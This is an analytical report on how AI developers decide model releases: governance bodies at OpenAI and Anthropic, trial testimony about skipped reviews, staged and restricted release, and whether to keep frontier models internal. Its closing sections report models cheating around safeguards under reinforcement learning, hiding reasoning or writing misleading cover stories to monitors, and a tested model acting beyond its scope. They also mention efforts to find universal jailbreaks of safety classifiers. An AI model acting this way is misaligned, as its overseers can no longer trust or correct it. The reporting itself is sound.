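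That authority became part of a legal agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the new corporation. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can require stronger safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair can attend the corporation's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)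 lists very similar terms.

The right to approve a release and the power to halt one can lead to different results. Suppose OpenAI's leadership schedules a launch for Friday and the committee's part-time members haven't finished reading the test results. The launch would have to wait if it needed the committee's approval, but if the committee only had the power to halt it, the launch would go ahead unless the members intervened. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle which power the committee has, or explained which decisions it counts as concerning "safety and security".

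Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests that the committee does have to approve major models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its "final review", which also delayed the model. Kolter said there had been no pushback. The testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether the company would have accepted a delay so easily for a more valuable launch.

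The same advocates doubt that the committee can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. They found no public evidence that it had staff of its own. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the corporation's board, though OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

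OpenAI has since given more power to people closer to the work. Under the monitoring rules it announced in August, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity themselves if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert in time. But this is a power to stop an experiment, and it is still hard to tell who has authority over releases. OpenAI's legal compliance framework, published in May 2026, refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides. That appendix dates from April 2025, before the agreements with the attorneys general. It lets the board reverse a decision but does not mention the committee's approval right. When OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, it wrote "we believe" and did not say who had made the judgement or whether the committee had approved it.

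### How a decision moves through Anthropic

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its safety framework. Until February 2026, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate, and they informed the board before going ahead. The current policy relies more on risk reports, in which the company must explain why it is proceeding.

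Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. GovAI explains that the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that a dangerous model adds little to what rivals are already doing. Their approval is not required if Anthropic argues only that the model is safe enough by itself. The rule therefore covers the argument that is easiest to abuse, but it also gives management a reason to avoid that argument and describe the risk as low instead. The policy does not require the board's approval for an ordinary release, so GovAI suggested requiring it for the most capable models.

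In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the right to "request external review of Risk Reports", to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and to receive "regular briefings". These changes keep the trustees better informed. A critical review could embarrass management into delaying a release, but management could still go ahead with it.

The trustees have much more influence through the board than through a briefing. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the directors within four years. A board can overrule a chief executive or appoint a new one, but using that power is slow and drastic, and poorly suited to a dispute over whether a model needs three more weeks of testing.

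| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and external reviewers |
| Approve | Chief executive or designee; Safety and Security Committee on safety and security matters | Management for ordinary releases; board and Trust for a risk report that relies on marginal risk |
| Stop | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release; board can reverse a decision | Board, through its general authority over management |
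| Receive information | The committee; employees who ask for a summary of the results and the advice | Trust, through briefings; staff with regular clearance, who see unredacted risk reports |

Google DeepMind and Meta have been less specific about who decides. In the frameworks they published in early 2025, Google DeepMind left approval to its corporate governance bodies, and Meta left it to senior decision-makers. Neither document names a person or committee whose refusal would be enough to stop a release.

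### Three releases and the reviews they missed

The best evidence of how such procedures work under pressure comes from OpenAI's earlier history, because former directors and executives testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission. Several witnesses described releases made without consulting someone who had expected to be consulted.

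Shivon Zilis, then an OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 "without any semblance of board communication", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ChatGPT was a chat interface for a kind of model that developers could already use, so managers may not have thought it needed the board's attention. But it became the company's most important product, and the directors had no chance to ask about it before its release. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in the case.

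OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, testified that Microsoft had made a version of GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it. Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

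The third dispute was about what Altman told colleagues. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When she checked with Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company, he gave a different account. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this account to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that if this account was true, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

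Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, so his opinion is not evidence that the events happened, but it does explain why a missed review can matter even when no harm follows. A review is useful only if the people launching a product cannot decide that it is unnecessary. If they can, they will tend to skip it when they are most confident, even if they are wrong.

### What the board's dismissal of Altman was about

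On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was chief executive again within five days. Natasha McCauley and Helen Toner, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

In a recorded deposition shown to the jury, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from other senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The launches fit this explanation, because the directors learned about the company largely from Altman and could not supervise releases if they heard about them afterwards or could not rely on what he told them about reviews. McCauley also said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing as the stakes for AI safety "were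 going to get a lot higher".

Murati testified that her concern was that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", which created chaos among the executives and undermined her in her job. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. She said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" that week.

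Responding to attacks on his honesty, Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). He argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. When Molo pointed out that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). OpenAI maintained that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt by Musk to damage a competitor. These answers do not explain why particular models missed a review.

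An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The result does not establish whether the launches were handled properly. The judge had told the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath and faced questions, but almost all of them had something at stake. Murati runs a rival AI company, McCauley had lost her seat on the board, and Altman was defending his job.

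The testimony only partly supports the common description of the 2023 crisis as a fight between those who feared AI and those who wanted to sell it. Campbell wanted the Deployment Safety Board to review GPT-4 before its test in India, and would presumably have been content with its approval. Murati wanted consistent leadership, which a delay would not have provided. McCauley wanted a chief executive whose word she could trust. None of them testified that a particular model had been too dangerous to release. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive during the crisis, said at the time that the board of directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

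In February 2025, Anthropic researchers could not tell whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would help terrorists. The company had hidden nothing from them and had followed its procedure, but they still needed more time because the model itself worried them. Someone whose main fear is catastrophe will object to a dangerous launch even when everyone involved has been honest.

However, fear of catastrophe can contribute to a dispute about candour. A director of a company with harmless products might forgive a chief executive for launching one without telling the board. McCauley expected OpenAI's products to become much more dangerous, so she had a reason to treat a pattern of evasion as intolerable before it led to any harm. In her case, the expected danger probably explains why the board cared so much about honesty, but the board acted against this particular chief executive because of the conduct she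 described.

Motives can also be mixed or disguised. A director who distrusts a chief executive's judgement about risk may win support more easily by complaining about dishonesty, since colleagues who disagree about AI can still agree that lying is wrong. An executive who wants more power may use complaints about safety to get it. For outsiders, the best evidence of motive is what people asked for before the dispute became public, and whether they dropped their objection once they got it.

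The crisis also showed that the power to dismiss a chief executive is a poor tool for controlling releases. The directors had no routine way to delay a launch, and when they dismissed the chief executive, staff and investors reversed the decision within a week. Kolter's committee has the narrower power to postpone a release, which disrupts a company far less than losing its leader, and has used it at least twice without a revolt.

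### What happens when any one person can say yes

In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone, and each has to estimate whether acting would do more good than harm. The person with the most favourable estimate then decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. As a result, the action happens too often.

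Suppose a release would do harm, with a value of −1, and five people estimate that value independently. Their errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person favours release if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five oppose release is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so if any one of them can release the model, the harmful release goes ahead about 58% of the time. If release requires a majority, at least three of the five must make the same mistake, and the chance of release falls to about 3%.

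Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one person's mistake can block a good release. If the release is worth +1, each of the five people has a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of them does.

| Who decides | Harmful release (−1) goes ahead | Good release (+1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 58% | 0.01% |
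| One person decides alone | 16% | 16% |
| Two people must both agree | 3% | 29% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

OpenAI's written procedure is closest to the row with two people, if the committee has to approve a release that the chief executive wants. Requiring both approvals stops most harmful releases but also blocks many good ones. A chief executive who decides alone but averages five independent estimates, instead of relying on one, can improve on these figures, making the wrong choice only about 1% of the time. This is the best case for an advisory group with no veto, and it depends on the chief executive giving each adviser's estimate as much weight as their own.

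The table gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If the harm from a bad release were 100 times the benefit of a good one, giving everyone a veto could be justified even though it would block many good releases.

GPT-4's test in India came close to the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe. Two companies had the model, and Microsoft could give users access to it without waiting for a joint review. The Deployment Safety Board was meant to prevent either company from acting alone because it was more optimistic than the other. Competing developers share no such board, so the least worried company can release a dangerous kind of model however carefully the others decide.

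Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position follow a "principle of conformity", which means acting less on their own judgement and more as the group would choose. They can talk to each other first, give weight to others' decisions not to act, or accept a vote. A manager who alone wants to release a model should ask why four capable colleagues assessed it and disagreed.

### Shared mistakes and pressure to agree

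The calculations assume that people make mistakes independently. But people inside a company read the same test results, hear the same presentation and often share beliefs about AI. If a test misses a dangerous ability, everyone who relies on the test will be too optimistic.

Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share, so the five estimates tend to be right or wrong together. The chance of a harmful release then falls from 58% to about 41% if any one of the five can release the model, but rises from 3% to about 11% under majority rule. If everyone makes exactly the same mistake, the chance is 16% under every rule in the table, the same as for one person deciding alone. A large committee therefore gives less protection than its size suggests if all its information comes from the product team.

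Discussion can make a group's judgment better or worse. A colleague who knows why a test result is misleading can improve everyone's estimate by explaining it. But if the most senior person speaks first, others may move towards that opinion without learning anything, and the group will look more certain than its evidence justifies. One remedy is to have each member write down an estimate before the meeting. Another is to give some members a different source of evidence, such as tests by people with no part in the launch.

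Pressure biases everyone's judgement in the same direction. Suppose a fixed launch date leads all five to overestimate the value of the release by 0.5. Each person then favours the harmful release 31% of the time instead of 16%, and a majority favours it 17% of the time instead of 3%. Majority rule is nearly six times as likely to fail under the same procedure. GPT-4o's testers worked to a fixed launch date and knew which answer would cause trouble.

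The way a company chooses its advisers can have the same effect. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, so it could in time fill the group with people who share its view of risk, without intending to weaken the group. The nonprofit's committee is more independent of management but still depends on management for most of its information. After the 2023 crisis, Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Directors without that experience will find it harder to notice what a company's presentation has left out.

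### What the people who decide stand to gain

Such pressure often comes from money. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

The nonprofit has no shareholders, but it does have a financial interest in the company. At that valuation, its stake is worth over $220 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost it more than $2 billion. Altman told the court that OpenAI had created "this extremely large charity", Fortune (2026) reported. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release would serve the mission by paying for medical research. The rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions excludes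 shareholders' profits as a reason, but it is less clear that it excludes funding for such research.

Employees with shares face the conflict more directly. Suppose an employee owns $3 million of company stock, and delaying a release would reduce the stock's value by 5% but lower everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would cost the employee $150,000. If they value their life at $10 million, a figure in the range that governments use to assess safety rules, the extra safety is worth only $10,000 to them. A purely selfish employee would therefore want to release the model without delay. But the delay would reduce the risk equally for 8 billion people, and the total benefit to them is worth far more than any delay could cost the company's shareholders.

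Many employees have argued for caution even when it went against their own financial interest. Shareholders gain from a successful release, but they also have a reason to avoid disasters that would destroy the company. However, they can lose no more than their shares are worth, and a catastrophe can do far more damage than that.

These interests affected the 2023 crisis, although it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Many probably signed the letter demanding his return out of loyalty or because the board had explained itself badly, but they also stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. A board that wants to overrule a chief executive has to expect opposition from employees whose savings depend on the outcome.

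Some decision-makers have business interests outside the company. Musk's lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with businesses in which Altman holds a stake, including the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. An owner of such companies can benefit when an AI developer needs more chips and electricity. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both its boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are large enough customers to be featured on OpenAI's website. These ties don't show that anyone made a bad decision for money, but a director whose company depends on a product may weigh a delay differently from one whose company doesn't.

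Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which was meant to keep them free of such conflicts. But under the Trust's 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The company's public share offering in November 2026 added many new owners, who can sell immediately if they dislike a decision. A falling share price puts pressure on executives and makes employees poorer, even without a shareholder vote. Caution does not always lower the share price, and Anthropic's shares rose when Amodei announced a delay in training. But investors may have seen that delay as good management, and they might react differently to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

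OpenAI is reportedly planning a public offering in 2027 or sooner. The advocates behind Not For Private Gain want the company to confirm that, after the offering, the nonprofit will still appoint the corporation's directors and the safety committee will keep its contractual rights. California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change that would materially reduce its control. The notice allows time to object, but contractual rights can still be renegotiated when a company needs investors.

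In a law review article on the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require every AI start-up to have a board-level safety committee, which founders and investors could not then bargain away. Such a law would not by itself give the committee good information or independent members, and without these the committee could approve every release.

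## Staged and restricted release

A chief executive or board committee that is unsure about a model can release it in stages, widening access step by step and making a new decision each time. Colleagues who disagree about the overall risk can then argue about narrower questions, such as who gets the model first, which safeguards apply to them, how long the stage lasts and what evidence would justify the next one. This gives those who want to release the model some of what they want immediately, while leaving those who fear it later chances to stop the release.

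### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI introduced the practice with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. None of these would count as a catastrophe under the definitions developers use today. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, though it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss the implications first.

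In May it named this approach staged release and began sharing the larger versions privately with partners who studied misuse. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

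OpenAI used the intervals between releases for research. Its partners at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious, but it still published the 774-million-parameter version. Cornell then asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 on a scale of up to ten. The smallest version scored 6.07, the middle one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

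That reasoning was sound here, because the increases were shrinking. But comparing each stage only with the one before can mislead a developer, since several small increases in risk may add up to a total it would have refused to accept all at once.

Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low for the detector to be used without other evidence. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but flag 49,500 human ones. Only about one flagged post in six would be machine-written.

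By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Some developers of similar models, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, also held back their largest versions, so OpenAI's caution seems to have influenced its rivals for a while. By November, however, other developers had published larger models than GPT-2, so the final delay offered little protection. OpenAI kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

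### Whether GPT-2 justified the caution

Many academic researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The company had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets, but most researchers could not examine it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay that set out the case for release, pointed out that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident about the harm.

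OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is only weak evidence that the full model would have been harmless in February, because the public did not yet have it and OpenAI could not see what people did with the smaller versions they had downloaded. The full model's longer texts often became nonsense, which is better evidence because it made the model a poor tool for propaganda.

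The fears were more accurate about the technology than about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". By 2026 it was reporting that criminals used AI to improve phishing, one of the dangers on its original list. Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later moved to Anthropic, has compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Restrictions on a model of GPT-2's level could not have lasted, because by 2024 anyone could train a similar one for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

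OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later said the company had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, replied on X that nobody had based the decision on that belief. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned, as it still claimed to do. He also worried that the company now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

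The 2019 posts mostly support Brundage. They describe an experiment with a real but uncertain risk of misuse, and they don't mention a sudden jump. OpenAI is right that it was partly practising for later models, but practising on a weak model caused researchers fairly little inconvenience, since they had smaller versions to work with during the nine months they waited for the full one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

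On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

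An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in or cause damage. Mythos Preview could write exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests and was a primary reason for restricting the model.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million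 in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's announcements about Mythos Preview do not mention any disagreement among staff over these decisions. This is weak evidence that everyone agreed, because companies seldom describe internal arguments when they launch a product.

Outside reviewers confirmed much of what the company had said about the model's hacking skills. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude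 Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

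The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This could reflect a better model, but the organisations were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. In Mozilla's Firefox browser, however, it found more than ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version.

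If Epoch AI is right, the case for restricting the model is stronger than the case that defenders can't do without it. Defenders could already use public models to find many flaws. Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to exploit those flaws, which attackers need more than defenders do, though it also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real and decide which to fix first.

### From selected partners to the public

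On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access, including providers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that general release would need very robust safeguards, which the company and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

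Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. Anthropic had worked on the safeguards throughout that time, and Dianne Penn of its product team told Fortune (2026) that it released Fable 5 when it did largely because it felt more confident in them. But safeguards described as undeveloped on 2 June can't have become robust within a week, so either that description was too pessimistic or the standard for release was lower than it sounded. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the April announcement set no measurable standard.

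Anthropic staged the release by ability as well as by user. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners, has its hacking safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This gave the public most of the new model's general ability and, if the classifiers worked, withheld its most dangerous skills.

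Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch to the weaker model. Outsiders invited to attack the classifiers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would defeat the safeguards across many requests, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks altogether. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for staff to notice and stop them, and it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help staff do so. Legitimate scientists lost some of the benefit of Fable 5 because it initially passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Anthropic planned to give a few researchers a version without that restriction.

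### OpenAI's wider tiers

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argued for giving many more defenders access to such models. Without naming Anthropic, it criticised the idea of limiting them to "a very small number of approved partners". It reasoned that attackers would not wait, that existing models already helped attackers, and that rivals and open-source developers would soon catch up.

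OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has several tiers. Ordinary users can get help securing their own code, while organisations that protect many others can apply for more capable models with fewer restrictions. Those who want more powerful tools must accept stricter identity checks, security commitments and monitoring. The company can move a user to a lower tier or remove access if it detects abuse.

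Adding tiers gives more defenders access, but also gives attackers more chances to get in. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use its account during a stage. The chance of at least one failure is 22% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.995^50) and 63% with 200. The extra defenders are worth this risk if the company can spot the intruder and close the account quickly, but not if one successful attack could be disastrous.

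The two companies' practices have become more similar. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers in September. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers that security teams can apply to join, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

### When staging reduces the risk

A release stage is useful if early users reveal problems that tests missed and the developer can still act on them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from limited use by the company's own staff. A model trained to work on long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps. It then restored access for a limited group. A launch to millions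 of users would have revealed the same failures but exposed far more people to them.

The developer also has to be able to withdraw access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after an order from the US government. A developer can close a stolen account, but it cannot withdraw access from a thief who has copied the weights, and its list of approved users then protects nobody against that thief. Companies that restrict a model because it is dangerous therefore also need stronger security for its weights, since the abilities that make the model dangerous also make its weights more attractive to steal.

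For a restricted release to work, defenders must also use the extra time it gives them. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Repairs were much slower in open-source projects, where volunteers often do the work. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to these projects. Some asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

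These were early figures, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. But it estimated that Mythos Preview had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, and that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. To fix all these flaws within 12 months, maintainers would have to patch about 75 a week, as many as they had patched in total by late May. In such a situation, paying people to write and check patches may reduce the risk more than another month of restricted access.

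A rival can also cut short the benefit of a delay by releasing an equally capable model without safeguards. The cautious company can still avoid making matters worse, but its restrictions then mostly affect its own customers. A company reviewing a restriction should therefore consider what attackers can get elsewhere as well as how its own users have behaved.

Restricting who uses a model can exclude criminals, but it gives much less protection when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Mythos 5 took actions that affected outsiders during tests by the AI Security Institute, which was as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could have chosen. Trusted-access programmes may increase this danger, because they give approved users versions with fewer safeguards. Starting with a small release still limits the number of copies running and makes them easier to monitor, but this is of little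 use if one copy could cause irreversible harm, or if the model behaves well until it has wider access.

### Who gets chosen

A company that restricts a model also decides who benefits from it. Project Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world. JPMorganChase could search its systems for flaws with a tool that most other banks lacked, while a small hospital with weaker defences had to wait. In a passage quoted by Willison, the open-weights letter that Microsoft organised in July made the broader complaint that closed models weaken competition and leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". OpenAI argues that the public benefits most when security improves across society, not only for "a handful of chosen users". OpenAI has a commercial reason for this view, because it sells to the users it wants to include.

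Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital that has never used Mythos, for example, is safer once Microsoft has repaired a flaw in Windows. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

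The reply is convincing for widely used software, but the hospital may also run old machines that no longer receive fixes, or a network that its own staff set up badly, and Microsoft will not repair those. Giving the hospital access might not help either, since OpenAI points out that many small hospitals, schools and water utilities lack the capacity to run such models themselves. OpenAI proposes to reach them through security firms and government-supported programmes, which would probably help them more than direct access.

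Even a company that chooses well who gets access has power over other people's security. It could favour large customers or exclude competitors while giving safety as the reason. Published criteria, like Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect, make this easier to detect. It would also help to let rejected applicants appeal and to set a time limit after which the company must justify keeping the restriction.

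### Staging and downloadable weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model through its own servers for some months to see how people misuse it, or share the weights with a few testers under a legal agreement. It can also give defenders time to prepare. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2, so the developer also needs to test what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

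OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in stages, as a series of increasingly large models. In August 2019 it wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to publish the full model. OpenAI could still have withheld the full model, but it could not have taken back the smaller one from anyone who already had it.

Publishing smaller models first also assumes that their behavior shows what risks larger ones will pose. This held for GPT-2, whose credibility scores rose gradually with size. But if a dangerous ability appears only in the largest version, people can use the smaller ones for months without finding it, and the developer will discover it only after publishing the full model.

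## Keeping the strongest models internal, or ceasing to train them

A company that stages a release expects outsiders to get the model eventually. By November 2026, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer expected that for their companies' strongest models. They were debating whether to keep those models internal, sell only narrow products built on them, or stop training stronger ones.

### The dispute that Axios reported

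On 24 November Mills reported for Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Mills's sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates, said that rapid progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

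Mills gives two technical reasons for the alarm. First, reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat whenever cheating raises its score, even if that means getting around a safeguard. Second, monitoring a model's written reasoning had become less reliable because, according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". One researcher expected that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

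Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that the debate was taking place. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

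### What the anonymous sources can establish

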